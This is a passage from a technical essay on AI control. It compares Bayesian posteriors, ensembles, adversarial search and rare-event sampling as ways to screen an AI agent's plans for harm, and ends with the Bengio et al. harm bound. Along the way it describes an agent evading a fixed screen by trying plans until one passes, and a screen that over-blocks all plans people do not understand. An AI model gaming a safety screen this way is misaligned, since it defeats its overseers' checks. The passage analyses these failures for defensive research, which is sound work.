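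Both limits fail if the members are not posterior samples. When 100 ordinary networks all predict no harm, the binomial calculation gives an upper limit on how often training produces a network that predicts harm. That frequency may differ from the posterior mass of such networks. Mingard and colleagues found discrepancies of up to about tenfold even for common functions. A tenfold discrepancy would raise the limit from 0.03 to 0.3, and nobody has a reliable figure for rare functions. Samplers have a similar problem when successive samples resemble each other. If a thousand samples from a slow chain are equivalent to only 20 independent ones, the limit is 0.14.

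The agent can also defeat the calculation by choosing its plans after the company has drawn the samples. Suppose it considers a thousand plans, and for each one, models with 3% of the posterior probability predict harm. On average, a fixed set of 100 samples will include no harm-predicting model for about 48 of the plans, and an agent that tries plans until one passes will find one of these.

### Searching for a hypothesis that predicts harm

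Anyone who can calculate prior times likelihood can search for the hypotheses that matter instead of waiting for them to turn up. The search looks for the hypothesis with the highest value of

log P(D | h) + log P(h)

among those that predict harm from the plan. One successful search could do the work of 1,500 samples.

To turn the score into a posterior weight, the engineer divides it by the sum of the scores of all hypotheses. That sum is unknown, but the hypotheses found so far give a lower limit on it, and therefore an upper limit on the weight. In the original three-hypothesis example, the scores added up to 0.68. If a search found a fourth hypothesis with a score of 0.00136, its weight would be at most 0.00136/0.68136, or 0.2%. Finding more hypotheses would lower that limit.

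A search that finds nothing doesn't give an upper bound like 3/N, because the algorithm may have looked in the wrong places. The company might therefore want to use both methods, sampling to bound the total mass and searching to find specific dangers.

An engineer can imitate the search with ordinary networks by training one more member to fit the old records and also call the new plan harmful. If it can do both, the records don't rule the harm out. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models*, developed a method of this kind, called QUAM. It starts from a trained network with weights w and looks for a change δ that maximises

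D(p(y | x, w), p(y | x, w + δ)), subject to log p(w | D) − log p(w + δ | D) ≤ γ

where the function D(·, ·) measures how far apart the two predictions for the new input x are, and γ is the loss of fit that the engineer will tolerate. In practice, the algorithm adds a penalty for fitting the training data too badly and increases it in stages. Repeated searches tended to end at similar predictions, so the researchers ran a separate search for each possible class. For the company's screen, one search would aim for "harmful" and another for "harmless".

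On a small artificial problem where the researchers could run HMC, QUAM matched the HMC uncertainty more closely than deep ensembles and the other methods they tried. Those methods missed uncertainty far from the boundary between the two classes. The researchers also tested QUAM on photographs, changing only the last layer of a large image classifier. The table gives AUROC for detecting unfamiliar objects, images chosen because they fool classifiers, and the classifier's own mistakes on ordinary images.

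| Method | Unfamiliar objects | Misleading images | Own mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUAM, last layer | 0.753 | 0.872 | 0.904 |
| Ensemble of whole networks | 0.709 | 0.874 | 0.780 |
| MCMC, last layer | 0.677 | 0.799 | 0.772 |
| Ensemble of last layers | 0.562 | 0.686 | 0.657 |
| Original classifier's own uncertainty | 0.626 | 0.792 | 0.867 |

These results are relevant to Greenblatt's idea of applying Bayesian methods only to a small head. Sampling the last layer worked better than an ensemble of last layers but worse than an ensemble of whole networks. Searching the same layer for disagreement matched or beat both, so the search may matter more here than accurate sampling.

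QUAM has to search again for every new input. Even so, Schweighofer and colleagues report that running it on both sets of unusual images, with a thousand searches per image, took less computation than training one more full network. The searches needed so little computation because they changed only the last layer. As with any small head, searching over that layer can't reveal a danger if the layer's inputs contain no information about it.

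### Why a good fit is not posterior mass

A large network can usually memorise one odd example with hardly any loss of fit. If the engineer adds the key plan to 10,000 records and labels it harmful, training will probably fit that label whether or not the plan is dangerous. This produces a single weight vector with a high posterior density, which is little evidence of how much posterior mass lies on weights that predict harm.

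Probability mass is density added up over a region. Suppose the posterior density has two peaks of equal height, and the peak where the network predicts harm is half as wide in every direction. That peak has half the mass of the other if the network has one weight, but only 2⁻²⁰ of the mass, about a millionth, if it has 20. A search that compares only heights would rank the two peaks equally.

QUAM has this weakness. It weights each network it finds by its likelihood, adjusted by a "temperature" that the researchers tune. If two networks differ by 0.01 in average loss over 10,000 records, their likelihoods differ by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, but a temperature of 100 reduces the factor to e, or about 2.7. The weights can still help to rank inputs by uncertainty, but the company can't get a probability such as 0.2% from them. Schweighofer and colleagues mention fitting a bell curve around each network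 found, or starting MCMC chains from it. Either would give some idea of the width of the peak.

The problem is smaller for theories written in words or code. Each theory of finite length has a prior probability, so its score is proportional to its posterior mass, although the engineer must still add up the scores of different wordings of the same theory. This gives Bengio a good reason to search over theories instead of network weights.

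### Averaging or taking the worst case

Once the company has a set of hypotheses, it must decide how to combine them. We can compare the key plan with restarting a printer, where the hypotheses that predict disaster have a total probability of one in a billion. The limit on the resulting estimate is 0.05% in each case. The table treats the hypotheses that predict harm as one group.

| Rule | Delete the old keys | Restart the printer |
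|---|---|---|
| Average all hypotheses | 0.2%, block | 0.0000001%, allow |
| Take the worst hypothesis | 100%, block | 100%, block |
| Take the worst with mass above 0.01 | 0%, allow | 0%, allow |
| Take the worst with mass above 0.001 | 100%, block | 0%, allow |

If the posterior is right, averaging gives the right decision for both plans. It also gives forty hypotheses with probability 0.00005 each the same total weight as one with probability 0.002, while a threshold on single hypotheses would ignore all forty, as in the earlier case of the million models. In a small ensemble whose members each predict either harm or no harm, averaging and taking the worst prediction give the same decision at this limit, because one prediction of harm among ten members raises the average to 10%, which is over the limit.

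The case for a worst-case rule is that the posterior weights may be wrong. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (Löhr, Hofman et al., 2025) uses no prior. It counts a model as plausible if the model's likelihood is at least α times that of the best-fitting model. In the earlier example, where a bad prior gave the backup rule only 0.01, averaging put the chance of harm from the night-time deletion at 11%, and the screen allowed it. But the backup and hours rules fit the records equally well, so both have a relative likelihood of 1, while the chance hypothesis has 0.2. With α = 0.5, the highest estimate of harm from a plausible model is 90%, so the screen blocks the deletion.

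*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) combines the threshold α with a setting τ that controls how much bad outcomes count. Its rule minimises the average loss in the worst fraction τ of cases, assuming the least favourable of the plausible models. For the key plan with τ = 1%, a fifth of the worst 1% of cases are disasters, so the average loss in them is about $20 million. Setting both α and τ to 1 gives the ordinary expected loss under the best-fitting model. As α approaches zero, every distribution becomes plausible and the rule guards against the worst conceivable outcome.

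They tested the rule on a simulated car that must plan from old driving data. The short route crosses three hazardous squares and crashes in about 27% of drives, but it is still better on average than a long, safe detour. A crash rate of 27% would follow from a 10% risk in each square, and five crossings of such a square pass without a crash 59% of the time. After five safe crossings, an agent that uses only the best estimate puts the square's risk at zero, and making the agent averse to bad outcomes doesn't help. The set-based agent still considers crash rates up to 1 − α^(1/k) plausible after k safe crossings, which is 45% for α = 0.05 and k = 5. This is the binomial limit again, with crossings in place of ensemble members. The set-based agent took the detour every time and never crashed.

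This is good evidence against trusting a point estimate when the data contain no disasters, but weak evidence about how much an agent loses by being cautious. The detour was always the right choice, so an agent that always refused to enter a hazardous square would have scored just as well.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* by building both representations from the same predictions. For each input, they took between four and ten predictions from one model or ensemble. The distribution-based version gave these predictions equal weights, and the set-based version kept only the lowest and highest probability for each class. They tried three measures of uncertainty on each version, with six kinds of model.

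Neither version was consistently better. The best set-based measure had the highest average score for detecting unfamiliar images. On one pair of datasets, its AUROC was 0.830, against 0.817 for the best distribution-based measure, but the other set-based measures scored only 0.804 and 0.780. The choice of measure therefore made more difference than the choice between a set and a distribution. For withholding the least certain predictions, the best distribution-based measure did better in slightly more of the statistical comparisons, although the average scores hardly differed.

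This suggests that replacing an ensemble's average with a range won't improve the company's screen much by itself. Neither the average nor the range can account for a hypothesis that none of the predictions came from. The tests also measured how well uncertainty ranks inputs, but the company needs a probability to compare with 0.05%.

### The danger of blocking everything

Greenblatt's main objection to using very small masses is that some hypothesis will always predict harm. His example is a hypothesis that predicts harm whenever people wouldn't understand what is happening. He doubts that its mass would be especially low. If people understood every plan in the old records, this hypothesis fits the records as well as the truth does. A screen that blocks a plan whenever any low-mass hypothesis predicts harm would then block everything people don't understand, including many of the plans the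 company wanted an AI agent for. Another participant in the discussion remarked that an AI cautious about every possible definition of harm would be safe but completely useless.

In experiments from 2025, Löhr and colleagues measured this trade-off. They observed that ordinary ensemble members cluster around the best fit, so they started each of 20 networks with a strong bias towards one class, rotating through the classes. They stopped training each network when it reached a chosen relative likelihood. In one dataset, a hundred people had labelled pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and the share of votes for each label served as its true probability. The networks gave a range of probabilities for each class, and the researchers counted how often every range contained the true probability.

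| Plausibility threshold α | Pairs with the truth inside the ranges | Average width of a range |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 25% | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 41% | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 71% | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 0.69 |
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |

At a threshold of zero, the ranges always contain the truth because they run from 0 to 1 for every class. A screen that used their upper ends would block every plan. Low thresholds also made unfamiliar inputs harder to recognise. In a test with photographs of house numbers, AUROC fell from 0.948 at α = 1 to 0.582 at α = 0.2, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the networks' predictions differed on familiar images too.

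Someone replied to Greenblatt in the forum that an adjustable threshold is itself useful, since the company could choose how much weight a hypothesis needs before the screen takes it into account, and vary that with the stakes. The experiment gives this some support, because the new method could be adjusted along the whole scale, while an ordinary ensemble gave only one setting. At that setting, the ensemble's ranges contained the truth for 45% of the pairs, with an average width of 0.39, which is about as good a trade-off as the new method offers.

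Greenblatt answered that engineers can already adjust the threshold of an ordinary classifier or an ensemble. They can adjust a threshold on the estimated harm this way, but a threshold on the weight of a hypothesis requires telling small weights apart. The company can't distinguish a weight of 0.01 from 0.001 with ten equally weighted members, but it can with an explicit posterior if the small weights are accurate. Under certain assumptions, a theorem gives a safe value for a threshold on these weights. Greenblatt also pointed out that thresholds may mean little on unfamiliar inputs.

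Adjusting the threshold doesn't help if the wrong hypothesis has more weight than the right one. Suppose the hypothesis about plans people don't understand has a weight of 0.01, while the hypotheses about the archives have 0.002. Any threshold low enough for the archive hypotheses to block a plan also lets the first hypothesis block every plan people don't understand. More data could reverse the order. If the first hypothesis gives such plans a 90% chance of harm and the others give them almost none, each such plan that turns out harmless cuts the first hypothesis's relative weight by a factor of ten. After two harmless outcomes, its weight is about 0.0001, and a threshold of 0.001 lets the archive hypotheses block plans but not the first hypothesis.

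This works only if someone can confirm that those two plans were harmless. When people can't judge the outcome even afterwards, the case that worries Greenblatt most, the company has no such records to add. It would then have to lower the weight of the unwanted hypothesis by hand, which it could do only if it could read the hypothesis.

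## Asking about a plan the model thinks unlikely

Skalse's third claim concerns a different kind of small probability. In the case of the old encryption keys, the improbable thing was an explanation of how the company's systems work. Here it is the plan itself, as in the earlier case of a forty-step plan that the company's model of ordinary days almost never produces. By the definition of conditional probability,

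P(harm | plan) = P(harm and plan) / P(plan)

Suppose the model gives the agent an even chance, at each of the 40 steps, of following the plan or doing something else. Then P(plan) is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 10⁻¹², which is smaller than the one in a billion assumed before. The plan would turn up about once in 1.1 trillion simulated runs, which would take 35 years at a thousand runs a second. One appearance would not be enough, since it would show only whether harm occurred in that run, and collecting a hundred would take about 3,500 years.

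### Importance sampling

Statisticians usually handle rare events by simulating an altered world in which the event is common and then correcting for the alteration. This is importance sampling. Let p be the model's distribution over runs x, q the altered distribution (called the proposal) and A the event. Then

P(A) ≈ (1/n) Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] · 1[xᵢ in A]

where the n runs come from q, and the last factor is 1 if the event happens in run i and 0 otherwise. A run that q produces a thousand times too often counts for a thousandth. The estimate is right on average for any proposal that can produce every relevant run, but a poor proposal may need an enormous number of runs.

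Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, worked out how many. For a rare event, the number is roughly

n ≈ exp(KL(p_A ‖ q))

where p_A is the distribution of runs given that the event happens, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the engineer leaves the model unaltered, the divergence is ln(1/P(A)) and the formula gives 1/P(A), the same trillion runs as before. If the proposal instead follows each step of the plan with probability r, the divergence is 40 ln(1/r).

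| Chance r of following each step | Divergence | Runs needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27.7 | 1.1 trillion |
| 0.7 | 14.3 | 1.6 million |
| 0.9 | 4.2 | 68 |
| 0.99 | 0.4 | 1 or 2 |

The divergence adds up over the steps, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the total. With r = 0.9, an 80-step plan needs about 4,600 runs and a 400-step plan needs about 2 × 10¹⁸.

Too few runs usually give an estimate that is too low. When the logarithms of the weights p/q vary little, a simulation with a hundredth of the required runs has at most about a 10% chance of coming near the true probability or exceeding it. Chatterjee and Diaconis also warn against judging convergence by the variance of the simulated results, because a simulation that has missed the few runs with very large weights can look stable.

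### What conditioning does to an ensemble

Members of an ensemble may disagree about both the plan's probability and the harm it would do. If the company treats the plan as an observation, Bayes' rule reweights each member by the probability it gave the plan. Suppose five members give the plan log probabilities of −27, −29, −33, −36 and −41. The estimates of harm in the table are invented.

| Log probability of the plan | Weight before | Weight after | Chance of harm given the plan |
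|---|---|---|---|
| −27 | 20% | 87.9% | 2% |
| −29 | 20% | 11.9% | 60% |
| −33 | 20% | 0.2% | 70% |
| −36 | 20% | 0.01% | 80% |
| −41 | 20% | under 0.0001% | 90% |

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted members that would be worth as much as these unequally weighted ones:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

It is about 1.3, so the ensemble is almost equivalent to a single network. The estimate of harm falls from 60% to 9%, and the plan passes the screen.

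Some of this shift is correct, because an exact posterior would also move towards hypotheses that made the plan more probable. But five ensemble members are too few to represent the new posterior, and its most probable hypotheses may not be among them.

If the log probabilities across the whole posterior follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, which is about the spread of these five, the divergence between the new posterior and the old one is 5²/2 = 12.5. About exp(12.5), or 270,000, members would then be enough. A calculation based on the variance of the weights gives e²⁵, or 72 billion. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that the two estimates differ because the variance depends on squared weights, so a few huge ones dominate it, while the divergence averages the logarithms of the weights.

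Samples from an explicit posterior collapse in the same way if the company draws them once and only reweights them afterwards. But a Bayesian learner that can still compute prior times likelihood can use tempering. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) suggests this method, which reduces the divergence by bringing the target closer to the proposal. The engineer could raise each hypothesis's probability of the plan to the power 0.1, then 0.2, and so on up to 1. With the same bell curve, each stage has a divergence of only 0.125 and reduces the effective sample size by about a fifth. After each stage, the engineer uses MCMC to move the samples to new hypotheses. Without this step, the weights would multiply across stages and the samples would collapse as before.

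This seems to be the best case for Skalse's claim. A finished ensemble has no procedure for moving its members towards the new posterior. A Bayesian deep ensemble can do this by continuing each member's chain, though the chains may stay near the networks where they started.

### Giving the plan to the predictor as an input

The company can avoid this problem by building a network that takes a plan as input and returns a chance of harm, as the backup and hours hypotheses did, rather than one that simulates an ordinary day. The network estimates P(harm | plan) directly without computing P(plan), so an improbable plan takes no more computation than a routine one, and five such networks keep their equal weights.

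Language models have this property too, provided the plan comes first. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) point out in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* that a model that writes from left to right can easily continue a given beginning, but sampling under most other conditions is intractable. It is therefore easy to sample what happens after a given plan, but hard to sample what an agent did on Monday given that every backup was lost on Friday.

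The company instead lacks similar training data. If it has 10,000 records, each of 40 even two-way choices, about 2,500 of them contain any particular pair of steps in the plan. About ten contain any particular set of ten steps, and probably none contains any particular set of twenty. A network can learn from these records that two steps are dangerous together. If the danger needs twenty steps to coincide, the network still returns a number, but no record supports it. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that if all we know about a model is that it was trained to predict, it could behave arbitrarily on unfamiliar inputs.

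A simulator can fill part of the gap, because the engineer can run the forty steps in it as often as necessary. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) describes a way to compress many such runs into one network. For each simulated plan x with outcome y, the engineer trains the network's estimate Ŝ(x) to minimise

(Ŝ(x) − R(x, y))²

where R is 1 if the outcome is harmful and 0 if not. The average loss is lowest when Ŝ(x) equals the probability of harm, so the trained network can answer in one pass. It will reproduce any mistake in the simulator, of course. The company could draw several simulators from a posterior over theories to allow for that, or it could use an ensemble of simulators.

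### Observing a plan and carrying it out

"The chance of harm given the plan" can mean the chance of harm once the company has learned that someone carried out the plan, or the chance of harm if the company orders the plan itself. Learning that someone carried it out is evidence about whoever chose it and what they knew, but ordering it gives no such evidence.

Suppose backups are missing on 40% of nights. Administrators check for a backup before they delete files, so they delete on 10% of the nights with a backup and 0.1% of the nights without one. A deletion has a 90% chance of doing harm without a backup and a 10% chance with one, as under the backup hypothesis.

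If the company learns only that somebody deleted files last night, it can infer that a backup almost certainly existed. The chance that it was missing is

(0.4 × 0.001) / (0.4 × 0.001 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.7%

and the chance of harm is about 10.5%. If instead the agent deletes files tonight without checking anything, the backup is missing with probability 40%, and the chance of harm is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42%. With the company's threshold of 25%, the screen would pass the deletion on the first calculation and block it on the second.

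A plan screen needs the 42%, because its decision determines whether the deletion happens. This changes how much Skalse's claim matters here. If an engineer forces the deletion in many simulated nights, the plain average of the results is 42%. To get 10.5%, the engineer would have to weight each night by the probability that an administrator would have deleted files on it. These weights make conditioning take so much computation, but they are needed only to estimate what follows when a deletion is observed. A plan screen estimates what follows from intervening, so it can leave them out.

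A predictor that takes the plan as an input may still estimate the wrong probability. If the company trains it on the administrators' records without including the state of the backups, it will learn the 10.5% rate of harm among recorded deletions. The engineer has to add whatever influenced the earlier decisions as an input, or use a causal model in which the plan replaces the usual rule for choosing actions. The causal theories that Bengio and his co-authors propose would allow this replacement, as would an ensemble of causal theories.

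The agent's proposal is also evidence. If the agent checked the backups before proposing the plan, the screen should take that into account. Strictly, the screen should condition on the proposal and intervene on the execution. How much a proposal reveals depends on how the agent chooses its plans, so a screen that assumes the agent is careful may be wrong if the agent is careless.

### How a rare condition picks its own explanation

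Hubinger and colleagues treat prompting a language model as conditioning on an observation, where the model infers which states of the world would most probably have produced that observation and then predicts what follows from them. In one example, the prompt describes Evan Hubinger, one of the paper's authors, moving out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he is going home to his family. He grew up in the Bay Area, so a model with enough information to rule that out might instead infer an earthquake, which even a very good predictor could not have foreseen.

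The same could happen with the forty-step plan. Suppose an intruder takes control of the agent on one night in a million and then runs this exact plan with probability one in a thousand, for a combined probability of 10⁻⁹. The agent chooses the plan by itself with probability 10⁻¹², so once the model has "observed" the plan, it attributes it to the intruder with 99.9% probability. Its prediction of harm would then mostly reflect what intruders do, even if the forty steps are harmless.

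In this example, an exact posterior makes the prediction less useful to the company because it correctly updates on the evidence toward an explanation the company did not mean to introduce. Hubinger and colleagues also stress that these conditions concern only what a model could observe. A log entry recording a successful backup could come from a faulty log, so conditioning on the entry differs from conditioning on the backup having succeeded.

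### Sampling text under a condition

The company may still have questions that need real conditioning. For example, it might want to know which sequences of actions could lead to the loss of every backup, so it can guard against them. Putting a plan at the start of a prompt doesn't help, because the plan is what the company is looking for.

Hu and colleagues, who include Bengio, train a language model to answer such questions by amortised inference. Given a beginning X and an end Y, they want a middle Z with probability

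P(Z | X, Y) ∝ p(XZY)

where p is the original language model. Computing p(XZY) for any one candidate is easy, but sampling Z in the right proportions isn't. They fine-tune a copy of the model as a GFlowNet, with p(XZY) as the score, so that it generates each middle about as often as it should.

They first tried the training method on a simple distribution, random whole numbers. Before this training, the output of a model with six billion weights had a KL divergence from uniform of 3.37, and the training reduced this to about 0.0001. In a story task, the model had to supply the fourth of five sentences. The GFlowNet scored 0.184 on a measure of similarity to the real sentence, compared with 0.094 for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data and 0.081 for prompting. The gains were larger in arithmetic, where Z is the working between a question and its answer.

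| Accuracy in arithmetic | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers (none in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet fine-tuning | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| Reward-maximising training | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |

These results suggest that a network can learn to sample under conditions it could not handle before. The story and arithmetic tests measure the quality of the generated text, but not whether each possible middle appears with the right probability. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that exploration remains an open problem, and a condition that very few texts meet would make it harder. They also say that the method improves inference without improving the model's knowledge, so if the original model is wrong about backups, the fine-tuned copy will still sample from the wrong distribution.

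*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that does more of its computation at query time. The method writes many texts in parallel and, after each token (a word or part of a word), scores the unfinished texts, copies the promising ones and drops others. The score comes from a learned "twist function", which ideally gives the probability that an unfinished text will meet the condition. In the company's simulation, the method would copy the runs in which one backup has already gone. The estimate of the condition's probability is right on average even if the twist function is poor, but a poor one needs more parallel texts.

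The researchers tested this on a small model that writes children's stories, sampling for stories that a classifier was more than 99% sure were toxic. Plain sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts to find one. Importance sampling with the unaltered model as proposal generally found none. The method needed orders of magnitude fewer samples when the learned twists also guided the choice of each token than when the unaltered model was the proposal.

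It did much worse when the condition was a specific piece of text that had to follow the generated passage, which is closer to asking about one particular plan. In a related toxicity test, the divergence of the best-known version from the target was 1.07, which by Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule corresponds to about three samples. For the specific text it was 8.87, or about 7,000 samples. The best rival method reached 4.90, or about 130 samples. The rule is only approximate here, but it shows that the number of samples needed rises quickly as the condition narrows.

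### Estimating how often a model produces a rare output

The company might also ask how often its agent would write a disastrous plan. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, built a benchmark for a simpler version of this question. For language models with one, two or four layers, they asked how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice. The true probabilities lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Wu and Hilton measured them with about 4.3 billion random inputs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

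Importance sampling outperformed methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations, which in turn outperformed plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a use for extrapolation, because importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the output. Such a search would fail on a model that computed a cryptographic hash, but one could still estimate the probability of a given hash by treating the outputs as random. Wu and Hilton also say that the behaviours people worry about, such as forming and executing a plan, involve long outputs or interaction with the world, which their setting doesn't cover.

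Their ranking is not very secure. Many estimates were exactly zero, which their scoring method could not handle, so they used the known true probabilities to adjust each method's results. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. On the same benchmark, they found that importance sampling over inputs often gave zero for the rarest outputs. Their own method divides the event into stages, much as nine stages with a probability of one in ten each give an overall probability of 10⁻⁹. It was usually the most accurate when over- and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, an older method that tends to overestimate did best, and a company worried about disasters might well prefer it.

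Two other studies from 2026 deal with longer outputs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026) measured how often safety-trained models give harmful answers to a fixed request. One model with eight billion weights answered each of 313 requests once, always choosing the most likely next token, and gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, at least one answer was harmful for 74% of the requests. The researchers also sampled from a modified, less safe version of each model and reweighted the results, which matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers.

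Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate the probabilities of much rarer events. They also alter the model to make the event more common, and they limit the alteration by monitoring the effective sample size. They explain that long outputs are difficult because the importance weight is a product over tokens, so small mismatches compound. A 5% mismatch in the same direction at every token changes the weight by a factor of 7 over 40 tokens and by about 300 million over 400.

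For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, in the setting that was easiest to verify, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the compute used for training. With 128 samples per estimate on a small model, 95% of repeated estimates for events below 10⁻⁷ fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth, on average. That accuracy is impressive for such rare events, but the company should not simply divide two such estimates, because if P(harm and plan) and P(plan) were wrong by a factor of 16 in opposite directions, their ratio would be wrong by a factor of about 250. Using the same runs for both would let some of the error cancel.

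### The comparison that is missing

Skalse's third claim is untested, because none of these studies compares a posterior over hypotheses with an ensemble. Each takes one model as given and examines its improbable outputs or text that meets a condition. Hu and colleagues do sample from a posterior, but it is over missing text, and the model that assigns the probabilities stays fixed. An engineer could apply any of these methods to every member of an ensemble, so their success favours neither posteriors nor ensembles.

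A test could use a simulated network with 20 yes-or-no steps and a thousand hypotheses. That makes about a million plans and a billion combinations of plan and hypothesis, few enough for a computer to calculate every answer exactly. Researchers would give an ensemble and a Bayesian learner the same hypotheses, prior and computing budget, and ask both about plans that every hypothesis makes very improbable. They should ask each question twice, treating the plan first as an observation and then as an intervention. The Bayesian learner has a plausible advantage when the plan is an observation, because it can move to new hypotheses as the weights on the old ones collapse. When the plan is an intervention, which is the form screening most often requires, the weights do not change, so this reason for an advantage does not apply.

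## Proving a bound on harm

Nobody can test a screen on every plan an agent might write, so the company would like a proof. Skalse's second claim was that such guarantees may be easier to prove for a Bayesian learner. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the most relevant one, an upper limit on the true probability of harm. The proof assumes that one hypothesis on the list is true and that the prior gave it some weight, but nobody has to know which hypothesis it is.

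### The true hypothesis keeps some of its weight

The first step of the proof is to work out how far bad luck can lower the weight of the true hypothesis. Suppose the backup rule is true and has a weight of 0.5, the hours rule has 0.3, and the chance hypothesis has 0.2. If the agent deletes files in working hours with no backup, the true probability of harm is 90%. The weighted average of the three predictions is 76%.

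| Outcome | True probability | Averaged prediction | New weight of backup | One divided by that weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.592 | 1.69 |
| No harm | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.208 | 4.80 |

Weighted by the true probabilities, the last column averages 2.0, which is exactly where it started, at 1/0.5. The same thing happens with any numbers. Let w be the current weight of the true hypothesis, p\*(z) the true probability of outcome z, and p̄(z) the averaged prediction. Bayes' rule changes the weight to w · p\*(z)/p̄(z), so the inverse weight will on average be

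Σ p\*(z) · p̄(z) / (w · p\*(z)) = (1/w) Σ p̄(z) ≤ 1/w

where the sum runs over the outcomes that can really occur. Mathematicians call a quantity that never rises on average, whatever has happened so far, a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, a positive quantity of this kind has a probability of at most 1/k of ever reaching k times its starting value. (If it had a better chance than that, a trader could buy at the starting price, sell at k times the price, and profit on average.)

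Setting k = 1/δ gives Proposition 4.2 of the paper. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every time t,

P(h\* | Dₜ) ≥ δ · P(h\*)

where h\* is the true hypothesis and Dₜ the data up to time t. With a prior of 0.5 and δ = 0.05, there is a 95% chance that the backup rule's weight never falls below 0.025, however many records arrive. The records don't have to be independent of each other. The agent can choose its plans in the light of earlier results, and the mix of plans can change over the years.

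### From weights to a bound

The screen now ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight. It keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. Proposition 4.5 applies to the set of hypotheses that remain. If α < δ · P(h\*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every plan,

P(harm | plan, h\*) ≤ the highest P(harm | plan, h) of any h in the set

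The true hypothesis keeps a weight of at least δ · P(h\*), which is more than α. No combined weight exceeds 1, so the true hypothesis is always in the set. The highest estimate in the set is then at least as high as the true hypothesis's estimate.

The bound covers every plan at once, so an agent can't get around it by trying plans until a harmful one passes. That tactic works against a fixed sample of 100 networks, as we saw in the arithmetic for small ensembles.

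Proposition 3.3 is simpler but needs stronger conditions. The records must be independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and no two hypotheses may predict the same distribution of records. The true hypothesis then eventually gets the highest posterior weight. From that point on, the hypothesis h̃ with the largest value of P(h | D) · P(harm | plan, h) gives a probability of harm at least as high as the true one, because a hypothesis with less weight can only have a larger product if it predicts a higher probability of harm. The company cannot tell from the proposition when that point has come.

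The maintenance example shows why the extra conditions matter. No number of old records can distinguish the backup rule from the hours rule, so the true rule need not have the largest product. With the bad prior of 0.01 on the backup rule, the hours rule has the largest product, and its estimate for the night-time deletion is 10%. If the backup rule is true, the real figure is 90% and the bound fails. Proposition 4.5 does not require the hypotheses to differ. With α just under 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, the backup rule's posterior weight of about 0.012 is easily enough for it to stay in the set, and the screen blocks the plan.

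### How small the threshold has to be

The catch is that α depends on the prior weight of the truth.

| Prior weight of the true hypothesis | α must be below, for δ = 0.05 | Most hypotheses the set could hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,024 (1,024 equally likely) | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ | all 1,024 |
| One in a million (a million equally likely) | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | all million |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ (a theory 100 bits long) | 3.9 × 10⁻³² | 2.5 × 10³¹ |

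The last column follows from the rule for keeping a hypothesis. The lowest-ranked member of the set has at least a fraction α of the set's combined weight, and every other member weighs at least as much, so the set has at most 1/α members.

This settles one problem from the 2024 exchange. A fixed threshold applied to each hypothesis separately would exclude a million equally weighted hypotheses even if all of them predicted harm. The theorem's threshold falls with the prior weights, so it excludes none of them. But it also lets any one of the million block an action, which is the over-blocking that Greenblatt feared.

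This also affects the argument over how many models are needed. A modest sample can reveal what most hypotheses agree on. Skalse compares this to choosing a building at random, which will almost certainly have a door. But the theorem depends on the worst plausible hypothesis, which may agree with hardly any of the others. The company would need about 61,000 posterior samples for a 95% chance of drawing a hypothesis with a weight of 4.9 × 10⁻⁵. For a weight of 3.9 × 10⁻³², sampling is hopeless, and the screen would have to search for the hypothesis instead.

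Bengio's original rule blocks a plan when a hypothesis's weight times its estimate of harm exceeds a threshold. This rule also has a guarantee, but a weaker one. The true probability of harm is at most the largest such product divided by δ · P(h\*). With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, the company would have to block every plan with a product above 0.000012 to be sure of staying below its 25% limit. The paper notes that this bound can easily exceed 1, and then it rules nothing out.

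### The exploding bandit

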